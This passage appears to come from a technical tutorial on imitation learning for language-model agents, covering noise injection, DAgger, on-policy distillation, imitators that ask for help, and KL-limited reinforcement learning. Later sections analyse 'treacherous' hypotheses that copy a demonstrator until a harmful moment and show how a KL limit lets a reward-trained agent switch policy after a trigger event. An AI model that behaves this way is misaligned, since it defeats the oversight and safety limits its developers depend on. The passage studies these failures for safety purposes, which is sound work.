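$$\frac{e^2}{\sigma^2}+\sigma^2,$$

where e² is the squared error on those recordings. If e² is 0.000001, the best choice of σ² is 0.001, and the sum is 0.002, two thousand times e². The σ² term appears because the disturbances shift the demonstrator away from her normal path, so the imitator sees too little of it. Part of this loss is real, since Zhang and colleagues construct a case in which training only on disturbed runs leaves a squared error of order σ⁴ even after many recordings. They therefore mix disturbed and undisturbed runs, and show that this prevents exponential growth if the dynamics are smooth and the demonstrator can recover from small disturbances.

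On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, sufficiently strong noise improved the imitator about as much as methods that collect demonstrations over several rounds. On a simulated humanoid, adding noise, the simpler method, was more reliable. All of these tests used simulators, where a disturbance that makes the robot fall does no damage.

An evaluator can test for exponential growth by starting two of the imitator's runs from almost the same state, using the same random draws for both, and plotting the gap between them on a logarithmic scale. A straight upward line means the gap grows by a constant factor at each step. If the gap goes from 0.000001 to 0.001 in 72 steps, that factor is about 1.1. Repeating the test with the demonstrator in control, or with no control at all, shows whether the imitator causes the growth.

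### Agents that produce tokens

The probability that a token-producing agent leaves the demonstrator's path can't grow exponentially in this way. With a finite vocabulary, an imitator can give the right token a probability close to 1, so the earlier bounds are useful in every environment. The chance of a departure grows at most in proportion to T, and the extra cost at most with T². Simchowitz and colleagues draw the same contrast between language and robotics.

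The distinction between discrete and continuous actions is less clear when tokens spell out quantities. An agent may write the coordinates of a mouse click, the dose for an infusion pump or the number of servers to run for the next minute. If the engineer it imitates sets a memory limit of 3,712 megabytes after looking at a graph, the agent will rarely produce the same four digits, so the measured error per step will be close to 1 even if its choices are sensible. Rounding every number to a coarse grid makes exact agreement possible, but Simchowitz and colleagues point out that the rounding error can then grow exponentially with the horizon. Agents that edit text files mostly avoid this risk, but an agent that adjusts a running system every minute is subject to it, so its evaluator should measure the size of its errors and how they develop.

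The case for chunking is weaker in software. An agent that writes a script of twenty commands and runs it without checking the output is carrying out a chunk. But a repository doesn't recover by itself, so a wrong edit stays, and the remaining commands may build on it.

Noise injection carries over better to agents that type commands, at least in principle. While an engineer demonstrates a task, a developer could occasionally run a slightly different command from the one she typed and record how she notices and repairs the damage. Choosing the disturbances is harder than for a robot, because a random change to a command usually produces an error message. The mistakes that matter are plausible commands with the wrong effect, and the agent itself is the best source of those.

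## Collecting corrections on the imitator's own trajectories

Noise injection shows how the engineer recovers from random disturbances, but a developer most needs to know how she would respond to the agent's own mistakes. The developer can find out by letting the agent work and asking the engineer, at each point it reaches, what she would do next. In 2011, Ross and colleagues turned this idea into DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), an algorithm with a theoretical guarantee. Most methods for correcting language-model agents on their own trajectories derive from it.

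### The procedure

DAgger works in rounds. With the engineer and the coding agent, a round goes as follows:

1. The developer runs a batch of sessions under a mixed policy. At each call, the computer executes the engineer's choice with probability β and the agent's choice otherwise.
2. The engineer says what she would do in every situation the sessions reach, whichever of the two acted there.
3. The developer adds these pairs of a situation and her action to the pairs from all earlier rounds.
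4. The developer trains a new agent on the whole collection and lowers β for the next round.

In the first round β is usually 1, so that round collects ordinary demonstrations and produces an ordinary cloned agent. After the last round, the developer keeps the agent that does best on validation runs.

The label is always the engineer's action, even when the agent's action was the one executed. If the agent edits the wrong configuration file at call 40, the dataset gains the engineer's correct call 40 and a call 41 in which she notices the wrong edit and undoes it.

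In the example of the ditch with an exit, the cloned vehicle had an expected cost of 48 over 1,000 steps because no recording showed anyone taking the exit. If it drives 20 runs, about two will end up in the ditch, and the demonstrator will label every step there with "take the exit". Once the retrained vehicle has learned to do this, each mistake lasts one step and the expected cost falls to about 0.1.

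Ross and colleagues saw the same effect in two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a person supplied the correct steering for each image, and a simple linear controller learned from about 1,000 images per round. After five rounds of DAgger the kart almost never fell off the track, and after fifteen it never did. Cloning did not improve with more laps, because a good driver's laps all look alike. In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned Mario often got stuck against obstacles, where the program had never been.

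The Mario experiment also compared schedules for β. Mario travelled an average distance of 3,030 per stage when β was halved each round, compared with 2,980 when the program acted only in the first round. The stages were about 4,250 long. Ross and colleagues suggest that occasional help from the program freed Mario when he was stuck, so the rounds collected more varied situations. When β fell by only 10% per round, Mario was still improving after 20 rounds.

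### Why the mistakes run out

Each retraining changes the agent, which changes the situations it reaches, so a new agent could in principle make new mistakes in every round. The proof uses a result from online learning, the study of predictors that must commit to a choice before they see the next batch of data. Let $\ell_i(\pi)$ be the rate at which policy π disagrees with the demonstrator on the situations from round $i$, and let $\hat\pi_i$ be the imitator that goes into that round. A *no-regret* algorithm guarantees that

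$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\hat\pi_i)\;\le\;\underbrace{\min_{\pi}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi)}_{\varepsilon_N}+\gamma_N,$$

where $\gamma_N$ goes to zero as the number of rounds grows. The left side averages the error rates of the successive imitators, each on a batch that it had not yet trained on. The term $\varepsilon_N$ is the error rate of the best single policy that anyone could pick after seeing all the batches. If one policy handles every batch well, the imitators can't keep doing badly on new ones.

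When the imitator acts alone in round $i$, $\ell_i(\hat\pi_i)$ is its error rate on its own situations. At least one of the N imitators must be as good as their average, so its error rate is at most $\varepsilon_N+\gamma_N$. The recoverability theorem, in which u is the extra cost of one wrong action if the demonstrator then takes over, turns this into

$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT(\varepsilon_N+\gamma_N).$$

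For the losses that Ross and colleagues consider, $\gamma_N$ shrinks roughly as $1/N$. After on the order of $uT$ rounds, it therefore adds only a constant to the bound, and the rest is $uT\varepsilon_N$.

With T = 300 and u = 10, that is about 3,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. If each round has only a few sessions, the proof needs on the order of $u^2T^2\ln(1/\delta)$ rounds, or about 27 million for δ = 0.05. The kart needed fifteen rounds, so these figures are no guide to how many a developer should plan for.

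The guarantee also depends on conditions that a language-model agent may not meet. Retraining on all the data so far is a no-regret method if the loss is strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped with one clear minimum), but a neural network's loss is not. Also, $\varepsilon_N$ covers every situation in the collection, including odd ones that only the early imitators reached by mistake, so a network with limited capacity may have a higher error rate on this collection than on the demonstrator's own path.

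The demonstrator's share of the control, β, must also shrink toward zero. The chance that she acts at least once in T steps is about Tβ when Tβ is small, so a batch represents the imitator acting alone only if β is well below 1/T. If β starts at 1 and halves each round, it drops below one in a thousand in round 11.

### When a correction comes too late

DAgger improves on cloning's bound by replacing a factor of T with u. If the cost is 1 when the database is ever deleted and 0 otherwise, a single wrong call can incur the whole cost, so u is at its maximum of 1. DAgger's bound is then T times the error rate, the same form as cloning's. The only difference is that DAgger's error rate is measured in situations the imitator reaches, while cloning's is measured in situations the expert reaches. The engineer can label every call after the deletion, but those labels cannot restore the database.

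Corrections can still reduce the risk if the agent usually makes a harmless mistake before a fatal one. Suppose a quarter of sessions contain a harmless departure, such as a wrong edit, which leads the agent to delete the database in 2 percent of those sessions. Suppose it also deletes the database straight from a familiar situation in 0.01 percent of all sessions. The total risk is about 0.5 percent per session. If corrections cut the 2 percent to 0.1 percent, the total falls to 0.035 percent. Adding more corrections after harmless departures won't reduce the 0.01 percent, because those deletions happen in situations where the engineer's own sessions already show the right action.

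To see which case applies, an evaluator can check whether the agent's serious failures in a sandbox began in states the demonstrator would never have reached. If they usually did, labels from such states are worth collecting.

The training loss doesn't measure how much harm an action does, so a network with limited capacity may learn to avoid a common trivial error, such as opening the wrong log file, but keep making a rare fatal one.

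### Bad rollouts and poor labels

DAgger collects corrections for bad situations by letting the imitator get into them. A coding agent can do this in a container with a copy of the database, where a bad run wastes only some computing time. A car on a public road or an agent with access to a live trading account has no such copy. Even in a sandbox, DAgger can miss rare situations. If the agent reaches a certain dangerous state once in 10,000 sessions on average, there is an 82 percent chance that the engineer won't see it in 2,000 sessions of DAgger.

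People also find it hard to label actions while something else is in control. Spencer and colleagues, citing work by Laskey and others, describe the task as mentally demanding because the person must give quick commands without feedback on their effect. A driver normally turns the wheel a little, sees the car respond and adjusts. If the wheel is disconnected, she can't tell whether her correction was large enough.

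An engineer who labels software sessions is not under the same time pressure, because the repository doesn't change while she decides. But she has to understand a history she didn't create. At a minute per call, a session of 300 calls takes her five hours. Each label is also only the first step of a plan that the agent may not follow, so she may never find out whether the plan would have worked.

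In the second half of the 2010s, robotics researchers proposed variants of DAgger that hand control to the demonstrator when the imitator gets into trouble. SafeDAgger trains a second network to predict when the imitator is about to deviate from the demonstrator, and the demonstrator then takes over. In HG-DAgger, a person watches the imitator drive, takes over when she judges it necessary, and provides labels only while she is driving. EnsembleDAgger trains several imitators and lets them act only while their actions agree with one another and are close to the demonstrator's. These variants make data collection safer, but they also cut short the trajectories that would show what the imitator does when nobody steps in.

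### Switching from student to teacher partway through

A developer who uses a stronger language model as the demonstrator no longer has to worry about tired or impatient labellers. Researchers call such a demonstrator the teacher or expert and the imitator the student. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues applied the idea to agents that fix bugs in real code in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections* (2025).

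They first compared the histories of cloned students with those of the teacher, turn by turn, using a model that converts text into vectors. On ten tasks, the gap fell slightly until about turn 10, rose steeply until turn 30, and then rose more slowly. This shows growing covariate shift, although a student's history can be far from the teacher's without being worse.

Lauffer and colleagues have the student start a session and the teacher take over after a random number of turns between 0 and 30. The teacher receives the whole history, rewritten in its own format, with no indication that another model wrote the earlier turns. In one session, the student failed to locate a bug in 29 turns, and the teacher then found it, wrote a patch and tested it. The researchers keep only sessions whose final patch passes all the tests, and they train the student only on the teacher's turns.

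Because the teacher finishes the session, the tests can show whether its corrections worked. This is impossible in DAgger when the teacher only gives the action it would take next. However, only the teacher's first turn follows a history written entirely by the student, so the paper does not claim DAgger's no-regret guarantee.

The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues from GitHub. The benchmark has known flaws. As Epoch AI reports in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), an OpenAI audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training and that at least 59 percent of the 138 problems it examined had tests that reject correct solutions. The absolute scores therefore mean little, but a comparison within one paper, with the same tasks and software, is still informative. These are the results for a student with 32 billion parameters and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as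 the teacher:

| Additional training | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 full teacher sessions | 36.0% |
| 961 corrected sessions and 961 full teacher sessions | 39.0% |
| 961 corrected sessions and 2,000 full teacher sessions | 40.0% |
| Corrected sessions, also training on the student's turns | 31.8% |
| Corrected sessions, without removing repetitive ones | 36.4% |

The fairest comparison is between the second and fourth rows, which use almost the same number of sessions. They differ by 20 tasks out of 500, or 4 percentage points. If the two results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 3 percentage points. Both models attempted the same tasks, so the comparison is probably somewhat more precise than that, but the evidence is not overwhelming.

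The paper also shows why comparisons between papers are unreliable. Lauffer and colleagues reran an earlier cloned model of the same size, and it resolved 36.4 percent of the tasks, whereas its developers had reported 40.2 percent. With the published figure as the baseline, the corrections would have appeared to bring no improvement.

The last two rows are at least as useful as the main result. Training on the student's turns as well removed nearly all the improvement, even though every session ended in a correct patch. The benefit comes from learning how the teacher responds to the student's history. Repetitive sessions, in which an agent keeps repeating one action or reading files, made up only 3.6 percent of the data, but leaving them in lowered the score by 3.6 points. For a 7-billion-parameter student, training on its own turns made no difference, while leaving in the repetitive sessions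 cut the score from 17 to 11 percent on a related benchmark.

Covariate shift grows over a session, so later switches should produce more useful corrections. With equal amounts of data, switches before turn 7 gave 31.0 percent, switches at turns 7 to 15 gave 32.4 percent, and later switches gave 32.6 percent. The results follow the expected order, but the highest and lowest differ by only eight tasks.

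### On-policy distillation

A developer who can read the teacher's probabilities doesn't need the teacher to act. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes an answer or completes a session, and the teacher then assigns a probability to every token the student wrote. Training lowers the student's probability for tokens to which it assigned a much higher probability than the teacher did, and raises it for tokens to which it assigned a much lower one. The log ratio of the student's probability to the teacher's, averaged over what the student writes, is the reverse KL, so the method directly targets the reverse sum from the chain rule.

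Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* cites DAgger as an inspiration. DAgger trains the imitator towards the action the demonstrator would have taken, whereas on-policy distillation grades the action the student took. Grading takes little compute because the large teacher model only has to process the text, while the small student model does the slower work of generating it. Each token is graded only on its own divergence, ignoring its effect on later tokens. Including that effect would be more correct mathematically but did not improve the results.

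Thinking Machines' example starts from an 8-billion-parameter model that has already trained on other models' solutions to 400,000 prompts and scores 60 percent on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems. On-policy distillation with about 77,000 prompts raised the score to 70 percent. Thinking Machines estimates that further cloning would need about 2 million prompts to reach the same score, and 9 to 30 times as much computation. This comparison relies on extrapolating the cloning curve, since nobody trained that model. According to Fu, Huang and colleagues, the developers of Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 report using on-policy distillation or a closely related method.

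Reverse KL places an unlimited penalty on any act that the teacher would never take, but the penalty only applies if the student takes that act during training. An act with a one-in-a-million chance per tool call would occur an expected 0.1 times in 2,500 sessions of 40 calls. Some implementations could miss the act even when training reaches a point where the student might take it. According to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026), developers usually compare the two models only on the handful of tokens to which the student assigns the highest probability, so the calculation leaves out a very unlikely but disastrous token.

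The method is weakest early in training, when the student's own sessions are poor and the teacher mostly grades failures. In a mathematics example from Thinking Machines, the student is asked how many ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan and treats the question as plain arithmetic. The teacher penalises the tokens that start the wrong line of reasoning but not the wrong final answer, because that answer follows naturally from the text before it.

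It is sensible to blame the first wrong turn, but the example also shows that a language model may continue a mistake already in its history. DAgger's bound is only useful if the demonstrator recovers after taking over. If the teacher continues the student's mistake instead, u is large, even when a better continuation exists. *Proposing Better Rollouts for On-Policy Distillation* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that on trajectories the teacher would rarely reach, its feedback can be noisy or misleading and can push the student into habits such as repetition.

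Most remedies give the teacher some influence over the trajectories. The simplest is to clone the teacher before distillation begins. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes first training a 1.7-billion-parameter student on a larger model's answers to 200,000 mathematics prompts. Cloning also introduces actions that the student would otherwise never try, which reverse KL cannot do because it is computed only on the student's own outputs. Even then, the paper finds that distillation works only if the two models have compatible reasoning patterns and the teacher has capabilities beyond what the student has already seen in training.

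Chen and colleagues instead generate text from an approximate blend of the two models. *CoRD* (2026) does something similar with a sampler that replaces as few of the student's tokens as possible. The share it replaces is the total variation between the student and the blend, so the sampler is a practical use of the maximal coupling. In its tests, students were 1.5 to 2.4 times further from the teacher on histories the teacher had reached than on their own. Ordinary on-policy distillation left most of that gap. A student will reach more of the teacher's histories as it improves, so training only on its current ones leaves it unprepared. Blending improved the average score on five mathematics benchmarks for all six students tested.

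There is also evidence that the student's trajectories don't have to be fresh. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) generates them once, from the student before training, and reuses them throughout. According to the paper, this is often better than generating new ones, which tend to grow longer and fall into loops as training goes on. The result is hard to reconcile with the no-regret argument, which depends on collecting new trajectories as the imitator changes. Perhaps a student's typical mistakes change little during distillation, so a single batch covers most of them.

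### Mixing turn by turn

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, compared these approaches on the same software tasks. Their students had 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a coding model with 30 billion. At every turn, they randomly chose whether to execute the teacher's or the student's action, but always used the teacher's action as the training label. They ran five rounds of 512 tasks each, then tested the models on the 466 SWE-bench Verified tasks they could get to run.

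| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on teacher sessions | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Turn-by-turn mixing | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Turn-by-turn mixing did best for both students. Its lead was largest over supervised fine-tuning, which is the same thing as cloning, but that comparison isn't entirely fair. Li and colleagues discarded every teacher session that failed the tests, which left the cloned students only 684 sessions to train on. For mixing, they started from up to 2,560 sessions, which only had to end with a valid submission.

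On-policy distillation is the better baseline because it had the same number of rounds and tasks as mixing, but it started at a disadvantage. The untrained 4B student submitted a patch in only 52 percent of the benchmark tasks. If the student did about as badly on the training tasks, the filter removed nearly half of distillation's first batch. After about 3,000 training samples, mixing resolved 20 of 100 benchmark tasks and distillation resolved 13, which fits distillation's expected weakness early in training.

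Li and colleagues also measured the divergence on the student's own histories, which is the quantity the theory is about. They had the 4B student attempt 100 tasks and computed the average reverse KL per token. With cloning, it fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 nats, then rose to about 0.126 as training continued. With mixing, it fell to about 0.10 and stayed there. Distillation trains the student to minimise this divergence, but the divergence was still near 0.126 after about 3,000 samples.

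They attribute the rebound to covariate shift, because cloning never shows the student how the teacher responds to the student's histories. Overfitting is another possible cause, since the cloned student went through its 684 training sessions three times. If loss on held-out teacher sessions fell while the reverse KL rose, covariate shift would be the better explanation.

A difference of 0.10 nats per token still adds up to a poor match over a whole session. At the earlier figure of 40 tokens per call, it comes to 4 nats per call, so after one typical call an observer with both models' probabilities would favour the student by about 55 to 1. Over 300 calls the total is 1,200 nats, compared with about 1,500 for the cloned student. Much of this may be harmless variation in wording. The improvement matters for performance, but neither total gives a useful bound on the probability of any event.

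DAgger's guarantee doesn't apply here either, because the theorem requires the teacher's share of the turns to approach zero. That share started at 100 percent, fell to 80 and then stayed at 60 for the last three rounds. At 60 percent, the student takes an average of fewer than two turns in a row before the teacher steps in, and its chance of taking ten in a row is about one in 10,000. The trained model therefore learned from histories that contain its own mistakes, but rarely from long runs of them.

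Li and colleagues used another language model to classify the failures. After mixing, the 4B student submitted a patch in 98 percent of tasks, and the classification suggests that most of its failed patches edited the right file but didn't solve the problem. Among sessions without a submission, 44 percent of the distilled student's ended in repetitive loops, compared with 23 percent after mixing. These percentages come from only about seven and ten sessions respectively, so each represents two or three sessions.

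### Do the gains contradict the theorem on queries?

In both software studies, students trained on corrections did better than cloned ones, although Foster and colleagues proved that querying for corrections need not help. Their theorem is a worst-case result for realizable problems, so the studies don't strictly contradict it, but it makes the source of the gains unclear.

Foster and colleagues identify one setting in which querying helps systematically. If every step has its own parameters, the bound for a variant of DAgger has u in place of R, the largest possible total cost. That can't explain results for transformers, which share their parameters across steps. A more plausible cause is misspecification, since a 4-billion-parameter student probably can't represent everything a 30-billion-parameter teacher does. Corrections direct the student's limited capacity to the situations it encounters.

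The benchmarks also measure how many tasks the student resolves rather than how closely it imitates the teacher, so a student could score higher while moving further from the teacher. Lauffer and colleagues keep only sessions that pass the tests, so their student learns to act as the teacher does when the teacher succeeds, which is a better policy than the teacher's own. Of the two software studies, only the one by Li and colleagues measures the distance between the student's and the teacher's action probabilities.

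Finally, the cloned students may just have needed more data. In the study by Lauffer and colleagues, going from 2,000 to 3,000 full teacher sessions raised the score from 34.4 to 36.0 percent, so cloning was still improving. Thinking Machines likewise expects cloning to catch up with distillation after about five times as many prompts. These results are good evidence that corrections are a more efficient way to improve an agent, but much weaker evidence that they can achieve something that enough cloning could not.

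### Choosing a method

Corrections are worth collecting only if the demonstrator can usually repair the imitator's mistakes. If so, the harm a failed run could do determines how much control the imitator can have during collection. The imitator can act alone for long stretches, as DAgger's theorem requires, if a failed run wastes only computing time. But if a failed run could injure someone or destroy data, the demonstrator should approve actions or be able to take over at once, even though the collection will then contain fewer of the imitator's own mistakes. If no rollout is acceptable, the developer can only use cloning and noise injection in a simulator.

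The remaining choice depends on access to the demonstrator:

| Access | Method to try first | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | Cloning with log loss | No examples of recovery from the imitator's mistakes |
| A person, for limited time | The person takes over when a session goes wrong | The person's time, and problems she notices too late |
| A stronger model, outputs only | Switching partway or mixing turn by turn | The teacher may continue a bad history instead of repairing it |
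| A stronger model with its probabilities | Cloning first, then on-policy distillation or mixing | Rare acts that never come up in training |

For every row below the first, the developer should keep ordinary demonstrations in the training data. DAgger does this automatically, and Lauffer and colleagues found in their experiments that combining corrected sessions with full teacher sessions worked better than using either alone.

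A developer can sometimes make an error recoverable. If the production database is backed up every hour, deleting it loses up to an hour of data and causes some downtime, and what the engineer does next becomes a correction worth recording. The backup has to be out of the agent's reach, because the data would be unrecoverable if the agent deleted both.

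## Guarantees for a single run that never resets

Every guarantee so far requires the ability to restart. The log-loss theorem's bound depends on the number of independent sessions, and DAgger runs each new imitator on fresh copies of the same task. Suppose instead that the coding agent looks after one production system for years without a restart. Its whole history then counts as a single session. With n = 1, a million candidates and δ = 0.05, the log-loss theorem gives an upper bound of about 34 on the squared Hellinger distance, which is useless because that distance never exceeds 2.

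*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) gives the example of a sales representative who deals with clients by email. Nobody can restart a relationship with a client, and no simulator could cover everything clients might need.

A low average error rate is also much less reassuring in such a run. Suppose the chance of an irreversible mistake at step t is 0.001/√t. The average per step goes to zero, but over a million steps the chances add up to about 2, so the agent has about an 86 percent chance of making at least one such mistake. If the chance fell as 0.001/t² instead, the total would stay below 0.2 percent however long the run lasted. A guarantee for a single run therefore has to limit the sum of these chances over the whole run.

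### An imitator that asks when its hypotheses disagree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator learns while it works. It starts with a list of hypotheses about the demonstrator's policy, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule whenever the demonstrator acts. It ignores its own actions when updating, so they can't count as evidence about the demonstrator's policy.

At each step it ranks the hypotheses by their current weight. It keeps a hypothesis if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. For each action $a$, it then takes the lowest probability that any of the hypotheses it kept gives to that action:

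$$\hat\pi(a\mid h)=\min_{\pi\,\in\,\text{kept}}\pi(a\mid h),\qquad \theta(h)=1-\sum_a\hat\pi(a\mid h).$$

If the hypotheses disagree, these minimum probabilities add up to less than 1. With the leftover probability θ, the imitator lets the demonstrator choose the action.

Suppose the coding agent repeatedly has to change the layout of a live database (a migration). It gives equal prior weight to two hypotheses about the engineer, and hypothesis 1 is true.

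| Next action | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Agent alone | Agent and engineer together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the migration | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| Back up first | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Delete the old table | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask the engineer | | | 0.2 | |

This imitator never deletes the table, because hypothesis 1 gives that action a probability of zero. Instead, it asks the engineer one time in five. An ordinary Bayesian imitator would average the two hypotheses and delete the table one time in ten.

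Each time she answers by running the migration, the odds in favour of hypothesis 1 rise by a factor of 0.7/0.5, or 1.4. If she backs up first, the odds stay the same. With α = 0.001, the agent discards hypothesis 2 once the odds pass 999 to 1. That takes 21 answers in which she runs the migration, which means an average of 30 questions spread over about 150 migrations. From then on the agent acts without asking her, choosing each action with exactly the probability she would.

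If hypothesis 2 were true, she would eventually delete the table when asked, and the agent would learn to do the same. The method makes the agent cautious about departing from the demonstrator, so the agent is only as safe as she is.

### The bounds on events and questions

The main danger is that the agent discards the true hypothesis after an unlucky series of answers. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the probability that this ever happens is at most α/w, where w is the prior weight of the truth. In the example, this bound is 0.2 percent. Lowering α to one in a million would reduce it to 0.0002 percent and only double the average number of questions, to 60.

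As long as the agent keeps the true hypothesis, the probability that it takes a given action on its own is never higher than the probability that the engineer would take it. Counting the actions she takes when asked, each action is at most 1 + θ times as likely as it would be if she were in charge. In the table, backing up first reaches this limit, since 0.36 is 1.2 times 0.3.

The agent therefore gives zero probability to any act the demonstrator never commits, unless it has discarded the true model of her. The chance that it ever commits a given act of this kind is at most α/w, however long the run. The bounds in earlier sections either grew with T or required recordings as long as the run.

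The guarantee is far weaker if she commits the act with even a tiny probability, because the factors of 1 + θ multiply over the run. Let p be the probability of some event within T steps if the demonstrator always acts, and let q be the probability that it happens under the imitator while the imitator still keeps the truth. The theorem is

$$q\le\frac{T^2 s}{\Big(\ln\frac{T^2 s}{27p}-3\ln\ln\big(1+\frac{T^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3p^{1/3}}\big)\Big)^3},\qquad s=\frac{|A|}{\alpha^{3}}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big),$$

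where |A| is the number of possible actions. As p goes to zero so does the bound, but very slowly, because p appears only inside logarithms. In the migration example s is 180 billion. To guarantee that q is below 1 percent over 300 steps, p would have to be below about $e^{-1{,}200{,}000}$. For practical purposes, the theorem is informative only about things the demonstrator would never do.

The same constant s limits the number of questions, because the expected sum of θ³ over the agent's whole life is at most s. The expected number of questions in T steps is therefore at most $T^{2/3}s^{1/3}$. (One proof outline in the paper gives growth in proportion to T², but the full proof gives $T^{2/3}$.) The agent may keep asking forever, but the share of steps on which it asks goes to zero. In the migration example, the bound only falls below one question per step after 180 billion steps, even though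 30 questions are enough on average.

The method does much better in simulation than the theorem guarantees. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda simulated a travel agency assistant who chooses four features of a restaurant for each of three demanding clients. The imitator had 531,441 hypotheses about the assistant, with α set to $10^{-14}$. Clients would quit if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked about 487 questions per run and no client quit. Clients wanted a recommendation on only three-eighths of the steps, so the questions covered roughly 4 percent of the real decisions. If all the hypotheses started with equal weight, the theorem's limit on the sum of θ³ would be about $2\times10^{50}$.

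These results depend on assumptions that a language-model agent is unlikely to meet:

- One of the hypotheses must be exactly the demonstrator's policy. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda accept that there will always be some mismatch with a real demonstrator, and leave approximate hypotheses to future work.
- The developer must choose α well below the prior weight of the truth, which nobody knows. They suggest a few orders of magnitude below it, but have no general method for estimating that weight.
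- The demonstrator must always be available. An agent that meets an unfamiliar fault at three in the morning has to wait for the engineer, and waiting may itself do damage.
- For the bound on events, neither the environment nor the demonstrator may react to who chose an action.

The method is also intractable because it would have to weigh every program that could describe the demonstrator. The travel example was feasible only because its hypotheses split into 12 independent preferences.

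### How many questions a long life takes

*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021) announced the result on a forum, where the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked how the number of questions depends on the prior weight of the true hypothesis. Suppose there are a million equally likely hypotheses, and each wrong one agrees with the engineer except on one occasion, when it predicts something disastrous. A question on that occasion eliminates only that hypothesis. The agent then needs about a million questions, compared with 20 if each answer eliminated half the remaining hypotheses.

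Cohen replied that most wrong hypotheses would make obvious mistakes early. Each early answer would eliminate many of them, so the weight of the true hypothesis would rise quickly. A developer can speed this up by having the demonstrator act alone for a while at first. The difficult hypotheses, which Cohen and Christiano call treacherous, predict her perfectly until the moment when a false prediction would do the most harm.

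Vanessa Kosoy sketched an algorithm for deterministic demonstrators that needs a number of questions roughly proportional to the combined prior weight of the harmful hypotheses divided by that of the truth, plus a logarithmic term. The dispute was then about the size of this ratio. Cohen expected it to be small because a treacherous hypothesis should be more complicated than the truth, since it has to compute both what the demonstrator would do and when to deviate from that. Christiano answered that the shortest program that predicts a person may not be a plain simulation of that person. If the truth took even 100 bits more to describe than a treacherous rival, the ratio could be about $2^{100}$, and the method would be unworkable. They did not resolve this disagreement.

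In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) take a different approach, without Bayesian inference. They multiply together the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, and require the agent's total extra risk compared with its mentor to go to zero. They first prove that this requirement can't be met in general, because any agent that asks for help on a shrinking share of steps is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if its mentor never would.

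They avoid this result by assuming *local generalisation*. When the agent copies a safe answer from the engineer in one situation to another, the added risk is at most L times the distance between the two situations. If the possible mentors also form a class that ordinary online learning can handle, their algorithm brings both the total extra risk and the share of questions to zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) builds on this idea. Its agent acts alone in states close to ones it has already asked about, and asks for help elsewhere.

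With L = 0.1, the average distance must be at most 0.0000001 to keep the extra risk below 1 percent over a million steps. The strength of the assumption depends on how one measures distance. The commands to delete a test database and a production database may differ by only four letters, so a measure based on text would treat them as similar when they should be very far apart.

### Training an imitator further for reward

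Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction. But developers often train an imitator further by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the agent to earn more of a numerical reward. To keep the agent from changing too much, they can penalise or limit its KL divergence from the original imitator. Cohen and colleagues examine this practice in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*. In 2024 they described it as universal among leading language models, and their 2025 conference version repeats the claim. Training methods change quickly, so an evaluator should ask the developer whether a particular agent in 2026 was trained this way.

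A KL limit that looks strict per token can be loose over a lifetime, because the lifetime KL is the expected sum of the KLs at each step. An average of 0.001 nats per token allows 12 nats in a session of 12,000 tokens, and 40,000 nats over a million tool calls of 40 tokens each. If the imitator would do something with probability p, an agent needs ln(1/p) nats to do it with certainty, so 12 nats are enough to guarantee behaviour that the imitator shows in one session in 163,000. The agent can also act exactly like the imitator for most of its life, which uses no KL, and then use the whole lifetime limit on one occasion.

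Even a strict limit on the agent's KL divergence from the imitator doesn't keep the agent close to the person the imitator copied, because KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality. If the engineer never deletes the database and the imitator does so in one session in 1,000, reinforcement learning could raise the rate to 1 percent with a divergence from the imitator of only 0.014 nats per session. The agent's divergence from the engineer would still be infinite.

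### Near-optimal reward for a fixed number of nats

Cohen and colleagues prove that an ideal Bayesian imitator can always be exploited in this way. Their imitator considers every computable policy and gives a policy whose program is ℓ bits long a prior weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so simpler policies start with more weight.

1. Choose an event that has never happened and is easy to describe, such as the first call made on a certain future date.
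2. For every hypothesis about the demonstrator, there is a twin that behaves identically until the event and then pursues the reward. Its program is longer by Δ bits.
3. Until the event, the two make identical predictions, so no amount of data can change their relative weight. Together, the twins keep a share of at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the imitator's belief.
4. When the event happens, the imitator therefore gives the reward-seeking policy at least this share of its probability, and an agent that switches to that policy pays at most Δ ln 2 nats.

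The number of extra bits is

$$\Delta=K(U)+K(E)+K(v\xi)+d,$$

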